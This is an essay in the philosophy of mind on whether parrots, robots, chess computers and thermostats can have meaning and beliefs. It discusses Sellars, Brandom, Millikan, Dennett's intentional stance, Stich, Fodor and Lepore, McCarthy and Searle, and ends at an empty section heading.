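Some rules are about what people ought to do. Anyone who makes a promise ought to keep it, and people can keep promises because they accept that rule. Other rules are about how things ought to be. Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour, and a clock that strikes at ten past has gone wrong, even though it cannot act and does not know the rule. By contrast, a piece of chalk that falls when we drop it gets nothing right or wrong.

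Sellars thought that saying "This is red" at the sight of something red, seeing, and inferring all fall under rules about how things ought to be, because none of them is an action. He gave the example that we can decide to look in the next room, but we can't decide to take it that there is a burglar there.

Parents know the rules that the child does not. They think children ought to say "red" of red things, and conclude that they themselves ought to point, praise and correct. As Sellars put it, "trainees conform to ought-to-be's because trainers obey corresponding ought-to-do's." He called the result pattern-governed behaviour. It shows a pattern because something has reinforced the behaviour that fits and eliminated the behaviour that doesn't, and the learner need not intend any pattern. Natural selection can also produce such behaviour, as it did with the dances bees use to direct one another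 to food.

All this is true of the parrot as well. Its trainer thinks it ought to say "red" at red cards and gives it nuts accordingly, so its squawks can be correct or incorrect, at least in the way a clock's strikes can. The training therefore cannot be the whole difference between the parrot and the child. The child learns much more, and in time this includes words about words. She learns to say that her brother used the wrong word, and then to catch her own mistakes. Eventually she can train other people and even propose better standards. By then she is following rules about what to do, which she could not do at the start.

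The child does not have to consult these rules whenever she draws a conclusion. Sellars compared two men who both say "All men are mortal" and then "No non-mortals are men". One man infers the second statement from the first. The other reasons that if he is entitled to the first statement he is entitled to the second, and then exercises his entitlement by stating it. Sellars said that this other man is reasoning about what he may say, not inferring the second statement from the first.

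### Dot quotes

Nobody could list everything that follows from calling something red, or say exactly which of these inferences a child must be ready to make before she means what we mean by the word. Gauker (2026) complains that Sellars never clearly explains the moves that are supposed to give words their meaning, and provides no basis for evaluating them. The complaint is fair for the 1974 paper, which describes the three kinds of move in a few lines. But Sellars could refer to a word's role without spelling it out, by comparing the word with one of our own, as he had already done in 1960.

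Take the sentence "'Rot' in German means red". Sellars analysed it in three steps:

1. The subject is any German "rot", wherever somebody says or writes it. In the same way, "The lion is tawny" is about lions generally, and not about an extra object called The Lion.
2. The last word, "red", is not doing its usual job, because the speaker isn't calling anything red. She is displaying the word as a sample of a role. Sellars marked this use with dots. A •red• is any item, in any language, that does there what "red" does in ours.
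3. "Means" is then a special form of "is" or "are".

The sentence becomes "'Rot's in German are •red•s". It classifies the German word by what it does, as we classify a chess piece when we call it a bishop. Sellars called this functional classification.

The dots mark a word's role, whatever the word sounds like. A German child's "rot" is a •red• because it has the same role as our word, though it sounds different. The parrot's squawk has hardly any of that role, even though it sounds exactly like our word.

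The parrot's squawk does play part of the role of "red", though, and Sellars allowed us to choose which parts of a role to count. Suppose Germans used "oder" only for "one or the other or both", and we used "or" only for "one or the other but not both". He said that for some purposes we could still classify "oder" as an •or•. By the same principle, someone who keeps a parrot to sort ripe tomatoes from green ones could say that its squawk is close enough to a •red•. Sellars also thought there was no sharp boundary between having the same role and having a similar one, and that similarity comes in degrees, as bishops are more like castles than like knights. So functional classification by itself places the parrot near the bottom of a scale but doesn't divide creatures that think from creatures that don't.

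### Reasons and persons

In his 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind", Sellars did draw a line, at least for knowledge. He held that when we call a state knowledge, we not only describe it but place it in what he called the logical space of reasons, the practice of "justifying and being able to justify what one says".

He applied this even to the simplest reports of what people see. In one of his examples, John sells neckties in a shop that has just put in electric lighting. He calls a tie green, but when a friend takes him outside, he sees that it is blue. John has always responded to colours reliably, but he had not realised that the light could make a difference. He learns to say that the tie *looks* green in the shop, and to conclude that it is blue. For Sellars, a person who knows by looking that something is green must also know that her saying so, in those conditions,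 is a good sign that the thing is green. A retrained parrot might change its squawk under electric light, but it could not give the lighting as its reason.

A three-year-old may not meet this demanding standard. Sellars accepted that her early reports need not have been knowledge when she made them. Once she understands when her reports are reliable, she can count those earlier cases as evidence. Sellars was attacking what he called the Myth of the Given, the idea that an experience can justify a belief without anything the person has learned.

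The practice of giving reasons needs people who can ask for them. In "Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man" (1962), Sellars considered how persons fit into the world that science describes, in which a human being is, in a phrase Akagi quotes, "a complex physical system". To think of something as a person, he argued, is to think of oneself and it as belonging to one community, whose members have rights and duties and can form intentions as "we". He did not think that a person has some extra part that science leaves out. Nor did he think that members must be human, since he mentioned dolphins and Martians as possible members. Putnam similarly said of the robot Oscar that we have to decide whether to accept robots into our linguistic community. Sellars also required the candidate to think of itself as a member, and the robot alone in its field has no community to belong to.

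### Jones and the discovery of thoughts

The account so far treats thinking as speaking or being about to speak. But people often think without being about to speak, and we ordinarily assume that their thoughts are inner events that cause what they say and do. Sellars ended the 1956 essay with a story about how people might have come to believe in such events.

He imagined ancestors who can talk about rocks, storms and one another's behaviour, but have no concept of inner thoughts or sensations. He called them Ryleans, after the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who had tried to explain the mind in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave. But they can say what would happen if things were different and, as Tripodi points out in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, they can discuss what their words mean.

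One day a genius called Jones asks why his neighbours act intelligently even when they are saying nothing. For example, a hunter at a fork in the track silently looks at the mud and takes the path the deer took. Someone might have said aloud, "The prints go left, so the deer went left". Jones suggests that something like this speech went on inside the hunter and caused him to turn left. He calls such episodes thoughts and holds that they also cause ordinary speech. Triplett and deVries, in *Is Sellars's Rylean Hypothesis Plausible?*, compare this with explaining how billiard balls behave by positing tiny particles modelled on billiard balls. Neither explanation is circular, because the model is used only to describe what the posited things are like.

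The Ryleans first apply the theory to other people, and then to themselves on the same evidence. A man called Dick notices how he is behaving and concludes that he must be thinking about deer. Jones then trains him to report his thoughts without first observing his behaviour. He applauds when Dick says "I am thinking that the deer went left" and Dick's behaviour supports it, and frowns when it doesn't. In time Dick can report most of his thoughts this way, and people begin to speak of his privileged access to his own mind.

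If our concept of thought is like Jones's, we can attribute thoughts to others on outward evidence, as people did from the start. People began reporting their own thoughts later, and others checked those reports against behaviour. If we could never have grounds for attributing thoughts to a machine because we can't experience them from within, the same would be true of our neighbours. The evidence can still mislead us, because in Jones's theory, thoughts are real inner causes with roles like those of sentences, and a machine could behave just as the theory predicts without having any such causes inside it.

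The story also bears on whether thoughts get their aboutness from language. Sellars held that thoughts cause speech, even though we can explain them only by using speech as a model. Using Sellars's terms, the philosopher Ausonio Marras says that speech comes first in the order of conceiving and thought in the order of being. So the hunter's thought does not need an interpreter to give it meaning, as a road sign does.

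Triplett and deVries disagree about whether there could have been people like the Ryleans. Triplett's doubts are mainly about sensations, which Jones introduces in a separate theory to explain how Fred can seem to see pink elephants when none are there. Triplett finds it baffling that people could fail to realise that pain was making them pull their hands out of the fire. DeVries answers that the hand starts to move before the pain registers. Triplett grants this but replies that hunger comes on slowly and still gets people to eat. For thoughts, the weaker point in the story is Dick's training. In their earlier commentary on Sellars, Triplett and deVries agreed that Dick's move from inferring his thoughts to reporting them directly remains "rather troublingly mysterious".

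Gauker makes a different objection, that Sellars models thought on speech people direct at themselves and so neglects conversation. This omission is odd, since Sellars put so much emphasis on the linguistic community. Unlike the silent hunter, who talks to himself, the child with the lemon was talking to her father and learned something from his answer.

### Association and logical form

In *Mental events* (1981), a late paper, Sellars extended his account of representation to creatures without language. In Akagi's reconstruction, the argument starts with a rat that has learned to leap at panels with triangles painted on them. Sellars thought that leaping was not enough for the rat to represent anything as a triangle. The rat would also have to be disposed to move from its inner state on seeing the triangle to another that counts as a primitive way of representing the thing as three-sided,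 or as having pointed edges. An animal that makes no sound can therefore share the parrot's deficiency, which is that nothing follows from its response.

Sellars distinguished two kinds of system that do make such moves. He called the simpler kind "Humean", after David Hume, who explained much of our thinking by the association of ideas. A Humean system goes from *smoke here* to *fire nearby* because something has connected the two states. He called the other kind "Aristotelian", after Aristotle, the founder of logic. As the Sellars scholar James O'Shea describes them, Aristotelian systems use explicit logical operators, the counterparts of words like "if", "not" and "all". They can also hold and reason from the general statement that wherever there is smoke there is fire nearby.

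Both systems will expect a fire, but Akagi argues that the general statement matters because it represents one of the system's own inferences, which lets the system inspect that inference. Someone who holds the statement can see stage fog at the theatre and wonder whether the rule covers this kind of smoke. An animal with only the association can only keep or lose the habit depending on its experience. Akagi concludes that animals can infer in accordance with rules but not about rules, and that this keeps their states out of the space of reasons.

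Judged by logical form, the robot of 1960 is more than Humean. Its tape contains a general "sentence" that thunder follows lightning, and resolutions that begin with "whenever". We would still have to check that these entries affect what the robot does. If an engineer erased the generalisation and the robot went on printing a thunder entry after each lightning entry, then the wiring was making the connection and the general sentence had no effect on it. Sellars requires the robot to cancel a generalisation after a contrary observation, which suggests that he meant generalisations to affect the robot's behaviour.

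The robot does less well on Akagi's test because it has no entries about its own entries. It cannot record that three flashes of lightning were too few to support a conclusion, or that an earlier inference was bad. So the robot seems to be ahead of the rat and behind a schoolchild. An engineer could presumably give it a second tape for assessing the first. Sellars's successors would disagree about whether that would put the robot in the space of reasons or only give it a more elaborate mechanism for correcting itself.

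### Brandom and Millikan

When Sellars introduced pattern-governed behaviour, he said it could arise through natural selection, as with the bees, or through trainers who know what they are aiming at. Brandom built his theory on the social side of this account, and Ruth Millikan, who had studied with Sellars at Yale, built hers on the biological side.

Brandom (2014) traces his central idea to Kant, who held that judgments and actions differ from what merely natural creatures do because they are commitments for which we are responsible. Brandom had already worked this idea out for assertion in *Making It Explicit* (1994). A girl who says that the card is red commits herself to its being coloured and to its not being green. She also commits herself to defending the claim if someone challenges it, and allows her listeners to rely on it. She and her listeners keep track of one another's commitments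 and entitlements, and the meaning of "red" depends on how using the word changes them. The parrot has made no commitment, so it has nothing to defend or withdraw.

For Brandom, a colour sensor wired to a loudspeaker is another parrot, however accurate it is. A machine would have to keep the score, give and ask for reasons, and take back claims it could not defend, though being made of metal and silicon would not in itself prevent this. An engineer could not find out everything that mattered by examining the machine in isolation, because commitments exist only where participants hold one another to them. Brandom also used this view against Dennett's account of belief. His view excludes animals, as Haugeland conceded social theories generally do, and makes it hard to see how the first community of speakers began.

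Brandom therefore saw little value in Sellars's discussion of the rat. According to Akagi, Brandom and Ulf Hlobil worry that Sellars, by sorting animal states according to their function, confused causes with reasons, a mistake he had himself warned against. Brandom also liked to say that by 1979 Sellars had passed from his "mature" phase into his "meshuga" (Yiddish for "crazy") one. Akagi replies that functional sorting requires only the kind of standards that apply to clocks. Rats, bees and robots can meet those standards without being able to justify anything, so Sellars could classify their states without placing them in the space of reasons. This seems a sound defence of Sellars's consistency, but it leaves open whether meeting such standards is enough for a state to have content.

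Millikan thought that biology could supply the standards. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she defined a thing's "proper function" as, roughly, what its ancestors did that explains why more things of its kind exist. A returning bee's dance varies with the direction and distance of nectar. Bees still dance this way, and still respond to dances, because the match between dance and nectar helped earlier bees find food. A dance that sends foragers to an empty field is therefore mistaken, even though bees don't ask each other for reasons. Millikan explained human beliefs and words in the same way. On her view, a parrot's brain may already represent fruit and hawks, but its trained squawk is poor evidence of what it thinks.

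Millikan's account makes content depend on history. She considered an exact double of a person, formed by accident, and concluded that it would have no beliefs, because nothing had selected its states for doing anything. A robot that came together by chance in a scrapyard would also have no beliefs, even if its wiring were identical to that of Sellars's robot. Sellars's robot does have a history, since engineers chose its circuits for what they do. On her view, functions that come from its makers are enough for its records to be true or false. A machine that had kept some of its inner states and discarded others through its own trial and error would have a better claim to functions that did not come only from its maker.

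Brandom therefore counts the robot's solitude against it, while Millikan considers solitude irrelevant. If the robot had learned to find the shed by trial and error, Millikan could say that its records represented the shed, but Brandom would still compare the robot to the parrot.

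## Dennett's chess computer and the three stances

For Brandom, whether we can credit a robot with beliefs depends on its place in a community, and for Millikan it depends on the robot's history. Dennett started without either condition. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett 1971) considers someone playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move. Dennett says players successfully treat such computers as having beliefs and goals without asking what the machines are made of, where they came from, whether they are conscious or whether they belong to a moral community.

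### One move, predicted from three stances

Dennett doesn't describe a specific position, but an ordinary opening will serve as an example. The human plays White, the computer plays Black, and the game begins 1 e4 e5 2 Nf3 Nc6 3 Bc4 Nd4 4 Nxd4. A white knight has just taken a black knight in the middle of the board, where a black pawn can now take it. Of Black's 29 legal moves, only this pawn capture wins the knight back. The others leave Black a knight down.

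To predict Black's reply from the physical stance, we would need to know the machine's physical state in detail and the laws of nature. We would then trace the effects of typing in White's move, circuit by circuit, until the machine printed an answer. Dennett calls this "a pointless and herculean labor", though it would work in principle. Random events among the atoms would not normally spoil the prediction, because digital circuits cancel small disturbances instead of adding them up. If the prediction failed, we must have got a measurement, a law or a calculation wrong. Only the physical stance lets us foresee a breakdown. For example, if someone has flooded the computer room, we can predict without knowing any chess that Black will not move.

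From the design stance, we predict the computer's move from its program. We can ignore what the parts are made of, but we have to assume that each one works, because a single stuck switch can make the prediction wrong even if the program is flawless. Suppose the program tries every legal move, adds up the value of the pieces left on the board (three points for a knight, one for a pawn) and picks the move with the best balance. We could do the same by hand for 29 moves, and would find that the pawn's capture comes out three points ahead of every other move. A program that looks many moves deep does far too many calculations for us to work through by hand. Dennett thought that by 1971 the best programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict in this way.

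The intentional stance requires no knowledge of electronics or programming. We assume that the machine works and is well designed for playing chess, and we ask what a good player would do. A good player would take the knight. This prediction takes only a moment's thought, but it is riskier, because a flaw in the design can upset it as well as a fault in the machinery. For example, a program that undervalues knights might not take this one. The prediction may also fail because we don't know what information the computer has, find several moves equally good, or are worse at chess than it is. This last limit is now severe, since chess programs beat every human player. Someone who correctly predicts all of a program's recaptures will still miss many of the moves that defeat him.

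Dennett saw no inconsistency in changing stances. The same person can use the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it. He also allowed that nobody has to take the intentional stance at all, since a player who declines to do so can simply "accept its checkmates".

### Working out what a system believes

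Dennett later set out rules for attributing beliefs and desires, which Stich (2011) quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a critique that first appeared in 1981. For the chess position, the procedure is as follows:

1. Assume that the system is rational.
2. Give it the beliefs it ought to have, considering what it can perceive, what it needs to know and what has happened to it. The computer has received White's last move, so it believes that there is a white knight in the centre and that its pawn can take it.
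3. Give it the desires it ought to have. An animal ought to want food and safety because it needs them to survive and breed. The computer's desires come from the game, and include giving checkmate and, as a means to that, winning pieces.
4. Work out what it would be rational to do with those beliefs and desires, and predict that. The computer will take the knight.

The beliefs in the second step must be more than stored data. Dennett's example is a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. He possesses its information in one sense, but not in the sense the computer needs to use information in choosing a move.

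We use the procedure on animals without noticing. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without having studied mice in mazes. Dennett thought the procedure would work even for creatures on another planet, however unlike us, as long as natural selection had shaped them. We would find out what harms and helps them, assume they notice those things, and expect them to act accordingly. He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it does not require them to share human feelings or foibles.

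The procedure seems circular. A man's standing under a tree shows that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and shows that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Chisholm had the same trouble when he tried to define expecting to meet an aunt without mentioning what anyone takes her to be. Dennett thought we get out of the circle by assuming that people and animals generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances, so his whole method depends on the assumption of rationality.

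### What Dennett left open in 1971

In the 1971 paper, Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He adds that a thing is such a system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" who is trying to predict it.

Dennett thought it a mistake to keep worrying about whether the chess computer *really* has beliefs. He defined intentional systems as those for which ascribing beliefs works, whether or not they have any. We could call what we ascribe "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and still predict that the pawn takes the knight. So in 1971 he neither asserted nor denied that the computer believes anything. He remarked that it is far easier to settle whether a machine is an intentional system than whether it really thinks. He also described the rationality of a machine that only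 plays chess as "pinched and artificial".

Ten years later, Dennett held the stronger view that anything whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. This does not follow from the 1971 definition without the further claim that having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

Dennett also denied that a successful intentional prediction explains how a system works. If we ask a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will say thirty-five. We can be sure of this because people are designed well enough to get the answer right and to want to get it right. But the prediction would also hold for any Martians we could talk to, so it cannot explain how human beings multiply. Dennett called the intentional stance "vacuous" as psychology because it assumes the intelligence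 that psychologists want to explain.

A scientist who calls something in the brain a "message" takes out what Dennett calls a loan of intelligence, because she assumes that something else in the brain can read it. She repays the loan by finding a mechanism that does the reader's work without understanding anything. In his view, artificial intelligence research works this way. It starts with a problem, such as getting the computer to consider the right information, and ends with a program.

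The behaviourist B. F. Skinner tried to predict bodily movements directly from physical stimuli, without assuming any intelligence in the animal. Dennett replied that Skinner's predictions were still intentional, because they tacitly relied on the animal's beliefs and desires. Suppose a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose for food. If the law it obeys is about movements, the mouse should still take four steps and jab its nose into the air when we move the bar an inch further away. But we expect it to take a fifth step, because we think it wants the food and believes that pressing the bar will produce it.

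### The program that got its queen out early

The designer of a chess program once complained to Dennett about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This is useful to an opponent, because weaker pieces can harass a queen that comes out too soon and gain time whenever it has to run. The designer said that one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet Dennett reported that nothing in the program, at any level, amounted to the sentence "I should get my queen out early". Sellars's robot, by contrast, printed its generalisations on a tape, where an engineer could look them up.

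Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, described several ways a chess program could end up bringing its queen out too early. In one, the program considers its weakest pieces first and turns to the queen only if none of them has a good enough move. This order seems likely to keep the queen at home, but the program's author, thinking of the later stages of the game, has made it give high scores to aggressive moves. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the weaker pieces' moves keep scoring too low, and the program turns to the queen much too soon.

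In another of Cummins's versions, the program has a poor plan for controlling the centre. Strong opponents exploit it until only the queen can protect the knights. Cummins says that getting the queen out early is then the *opponent's* goal. Against a beginner who didn't see how to exploit the plan, the program would presumably leave its queen where it was, and the designer's remark would mislead us.

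The example shows that we can have good evidence for attributing a belief, and can benefit from attributing it, without finding an inner sentence that matches it. This is awkward for anyone who thinks, as Fodor did, that believing something involves having an internal symbol for it. They would have to say that the designer was speaking loosely. He may have been, since the success of his prediction does not prove that the program literally had the belief.

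Cummins accepts that the information is somehow in the system, but he doesn't call it a belief. He wouldn't even if someone had written the instruction "If it is early in the game, deploy the queen" into the program. The machine would carry out that instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band carries out the rule "If pulled, stretch". The machine's record of where the pieces stand is a better candidate for belief, because the machine can reason from it and check it against evidence.

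An interpretivist could apply part of Cummins's test without opening the machine. A human player who believes that she should get her queen out early, wants to win, and loses ten games in a row that way will probably start to doubt it. If the program loses ten games and keeps playing the same way, then attributing the belief to it predicts its openings well but its response to defeat badly. On Dennett's terms, that would be a reason to think the designer was describing a habit.

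Dennett held more generally that attributing beliefs does not commit us to any account of what goes on inside. Stich recounts Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act just like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes copy Mary's as closely as you like. Sally computes the same actions differently, with delays and slips that may not match Mary's. The beliefs we attribute to Mary to predict her actions work equally well for predicting what Ruth and Sally will do. Stich objects that we ordinarily take beliefs to be inner states that cause behaviour, so a discovery about the brain could show that we have none. Dennett considered it an advantage of his view that hardly any such discovery could show this.

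### People who get things wrong

The queen example also raises a difficulty separate from the question of inner sentences. Getting the queen out early is usually bad chess, so Dennett's procedure, which assigns the beliefs a system *ought* to have, would not have given a chess computer the belief that it should do this. He could answer that we start by assuming a perfect player and lower our estimate when the machine plays worse than that, as he said we do with people. But he did not think we could keep lowering it for long. If we cannot count on a system to believe what follows from its other beliefs, he argued, we cannot rule out its doing something "utterly stupid", and we have no predictive power left.

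Dennett made the point more exactly with an idea from the philosopher John Vickers. For each system S, let T<sub>S</sub> be the set of steps that take S from one belief to another. If S were ideally rational, T<sub>S</sub> would contain every valid step, and S would believe everything that followed from its beliefs. No real system does this, so a real system's T<sub>S</sub> must be smaller. It cannot be empty, though, or S would not be an intentional system.

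Dennett could see no principled way to fix a set between these extremes. He compared doing so to adding an Official Tolerance Rule to chess, under which a game with up to *k* illegal moves counts as legal. If the average game in some population of poor players contained three illegal moves that neither player noticed, we would still say they were playing chess badly, rather than playing a different game in which *k* is 3.

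Stich replied that we describe other people's mistakes in terms of belief all the time. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, not that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. Or suppose an astronaut sends his craft into a spin by setting the controls wrongly. He could see an asteroid through the window and knew that its gravity was pulling on him, but he forgot to allow for it. This explanation is clear, even though an ideally rational agent could not have made the mistake. If we had to give up such explanations, Stich says, we would also lose much of our talk of excuses, blame and absent-mindedness.

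Another of Stich's cases is about blame. A safety engineer fails to stop an operation that ends in an explosion. His data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger, but nobody could have known this, because the theorem needed to derive the equation was proved only six months later. An ideal reasoner would have believed the equation anyway. We excuse the engineer because he didn't believe it and could not have been expected to. A colleague who had memorised the instruction to evacuate when the red light flashes, and saw it flash, could not excuse himself by saying that evacuation never occurred to him. Stich grants that such a blatant lapse makes us look for some hidden belief or motive, but he thinks Dennett went wrong by treating ordinary mistakes the same way.

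Stich thought that evolution would not necessarily keep such mistakes rare, as Dennett may have hoped. An animal that falls ill after eating one kind of berry may do well to avoid everything that looks like it. Most of its resulting beliefs about poison could be false, but where there is plenty of other food, this caution does it little harm and may save its life. Natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. Even a habit that usually produces true beliefs can be bad reasoning.

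Dennett conceded that people do not predict what their neighbours will do purely from ideal rationality, and that they also rely on what they have learned about human weakness. A chess player may say, "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen." But Dennett maintained that such lore is "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework". He also thought that these generalisations about lapses, if made rigorous, would become predictions from the design or physical stance.

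Dennett's answer seems to work well for the boy at the lemonade stand. If we point out his mistake, we expect him to be embarrassed and hand over two cents, because we still think he knows what coins are worth and wants to give the right change. His mistake is one failure in behavior that otherwise makes sense. The answer works less well for psychologists who study systematic errors in reasoning. They describe what their subjects believe and what they wrongly infer from it, and these descriptions seem to make sense even before anyone has explained the mechanism.

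Stich proposes that we measure other people against ourselves, not against an ideal. To say that someone believes it is raining is to say that he is in a state like the one that would make us sincerely say "It is raining." This explains why we easily attribute beliefs to someone who is bad at sums but struggle with someone who has bizarre delusions. Oddly, it also means that a computer that reasoned almost perfectly, but whose rare mistakes were quite unlike ours, might be harder to credit with beliefs than a careless person. Dennett's standard is the same for everyone, so it would favor the computer.

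### Do we have to assume rationality at all?

Stich thought that Dennett asked for too much rationality. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, deny that Dennett has shown that we must assume any rationality at all. They take him to hold that attributing beliefs to a creature necessarily involves representing its beliefs as mostly true and coherent, and its desires as mostly for what is good for it. They also take him to hold that we must, as an idealisation, represent the creature as believing whatever follows from its beliefs.

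Fodor and Lepore argue that evolution cannot establish that beliefs must be mostly true. If natural selection has given us mostly true beliefs, that is a fact about our ancestors, and it might have been otherwise. The appeal to evolution also seems to require that our ancestors really had beliefs for selection to favour, which is more than Dennett wanted to admit. At one point he suggested instead that the connection between belief and truth is conceptual, and wrote that a system for false beliefs "cannot even be given a coherent description". Fodor and Lepore respond by inventing "shmeliefs", which have the same contents as beliefs and the same effects on what we do, but nothing in the *concept* of a shmelief requires most of them to be true. If the word "belief" carries that requirement, perhaps we have shmeliefs instead, and it is hard to see what difference that would make.

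Dennett also argued that prediction would be impossible without assuming that people are rational. Fodor and Lepore answer that attributing beliefs would still be useful if people drew an obvious conclusion only, say, 87 per cent of the time. They add that we often predict people without that assumption. Some chess players always fall for a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once and only one can get away. We can set the trap again without knowing what is wrong with such a player's planning. We can also predict that the Moon will look bigger to people when it is near the horizon, whether or not we think they are rational. We need only a reliable link between one state of mind and another, or between a state of mind and an action, even if that link is irrational.

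The designer who warned about the rival program's queen was making a prediction of this sort, based on a bad habit he had seen in the program.

Dennett could reply that the victim of the fork is predictable only because he is rational in other ways. He knows the rules, sees the board and wants to win. Fodor and Lepore anticipate this reply and say that it needs an argument, since each of those facts may be only another reliable regularity. They seem to have shown that we can make a single prediction without assuming rationality.

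It is less clear that they have shown the same about attribution. In another of their examples, we predict that a newspaper boy will deliver the paper because we know that he intends to and that people usually do what they intend. But this takes his intention as given. If the paper landed in the pond every morning, we could not tell from a law connecting intentions with actions whether he was aiming at the porch and missing or aiming at the pond. We would have to ask which intention made better sense of everything else he did, and so appeal to rationality again. Fodor would probably say that the causal connections of the boy's inner symbols determine what he intends, but that theory of content has its own problems.

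### The exchange of 1974

In March 1973, Sellars presented "Meaning as Functional Classification" at a conference at the University of Connecticut, where Dennett and Putnam were among the commentators. *Synthese* published the papers, comments and discussions in 1974, according to Matsui's *Inferentialism and Semantic Externalism* (2020). Tufts University's digital library lists the intentional stance and functionalism among the subjects of Dennett's contribution, *Comment on Wilfrid Sellars* (1974).

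Putnam's comment became part of a famous argument in which he imagined a planet just like ours, except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" has a different chemical composition. Their word refers to that liquid and ours refers to H<sub>2</sub>O, even if no speaker on either planet can tell the liquids apart. Putnam concluded that the rules a speaker has learned cannot determine what her words mean. Matsui reports that Sellars accepted the social side of this and replied that words like "water" contain a kind of promissory note, which a later, better theory will redeem.

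Sellars's paper and Dennett's 1971 paper start from different places but have much in common. Sellars thought that we could, in principle, describe all the rule-governed regularities in a language without ever saying what a word means. In practice we have to translate, because it would be almost impossible to spell out the functions of words as explicit rules. Dennett said much the same about the chess computer, whose moves we could in principle predict from its circuits. Both also made attribution depend partly on the person doing it. Sellars held that how we classify a word is always relative to some purpose, and Dennett held that something is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it.

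Sellars and Dennett also agreed that a thinker has to be reasonably consistent, as Sellars's example of Tom and the rain was meant to show. But Sellars required only that a speaker's thoughts *tend* to follow patterns of valid inference and *tend* not to violate logic. The boy at the lemonade stand easily meets that requirement. Sellars could allow for mistakes because his standards came from the people who teach a language, and they expect learners to make them. Dennett derived his standards from the idea of an optimal design, which doesn't obviously allow for mistakes.

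Sellars and Dennett differed most over creatures and machines that do not speak. Dennett regarded language as one more useful ability, like flying or swimming, which some intentional systems have and others lack. On Sellars's Verbal Behaviorism, the chess program did not think that it should get its queen out early, since it neither said so nor was about to. Sellars also allowed for silent inner thoughts, but he would still have needed some state of the program to classify as playing the role of "I should get my queen out early". Dennett had stipulated that the program contained no such state, and he still thought the designer's remark was informative.

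## The thermostat and the question of where belief begins

A chess computer does something that people find hard, so it does not sound absurd to say that it believes things. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", went further in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), writing that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". An obvious objection is that passing a test for belief means nothing if even a thermostat can do it.

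### Three beliefs and a goal

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature and on when it is a degree below. In between, it leaves the heating as it is. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything. McCarthy added that it need not understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

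McCarthy called ascribing a belief to a machine legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that doing this isn't very useful for a single thermostat, since anybody can learn how one works. But different thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and the same three beliefs fit them all. When the upstairs of his own house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, and neither thermostat was mistaken. An engineer could have asked instead whether either sensor was reading low, much as Chisholm could describe the cash register without saying that it knew arithmetic.

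Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thought that a thermostat could not literally have beliefs. For him, the study of mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, and any theory that contradicts this is false. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and he could not see how a "hunk of metal on the wall" could have beliefs like these. He argued that if McCarthy were right, minds would be everywhere, and McCarthy's theory could not explain how a mind differs from a liver.

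McCarthy (1980) replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* that he had not ascribed beliefs to all machinery. He excluded telephones and light switches because ascribing beliefs to them is not the best way to express what anybody knows about them. But we can usefully tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. We would not need a number system if we only ever had to count a single object, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be a poor one.

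Searle acknowledged that he was asserting his starting facts without argument, and McCarthy disputed one of them. But the comparison with numbers defends only including thermostats in a general theory of belief, as its simplest case. It does not show that a thermostat believes things the way a person does, and McCarthy did not need it to. McCarthy (1983) rejected the yes-or-no question of whether machines have minds and preferred to consider mental qualities one at a time. In *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983), he answered the question "Do machines think?" with "Yes, but not much at present."

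### The lectern

Dennett's criterion of belief looked even easier to meet than McCarthy's, because it required only successful prediction. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) admitted that the intentional stance works to some extent on clams, apple trees and lightning. An electrician had told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes "gets tricked" into taking a worse one, and this was sound advice for protecting a water pump.

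Dennett then asked whether the criterion excluded anything. Suppose the lectern in his lecture room is a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We predict that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett gave two reasons for disqualifying it. We already knew that the lectern would not move, so the prediction gave us nothing new. We had also chosen its beliefs and desires to fit what we knew, and could equally have said that it longed to leave but believed the floor was about to give way.

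The intentional stance often lets us make predictions about people, animals and chess computers that we could not practically make otherwise. A thermostat is much more like the lectern. Someone who doesn't know how it works can predict that it will turn off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough, but an engineer gains nothing by describing it this way.

This seems to make belief depend on how much the observer knows. Dennett thought it would be intolerable if something were a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He answered that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. This answer is incomplete because the stance works perfectly on the lectern. Dennett still had to say what a chess player or a person has that a lectern lacks, without appealing to what observers find convenient.

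### Enriching the thermostat

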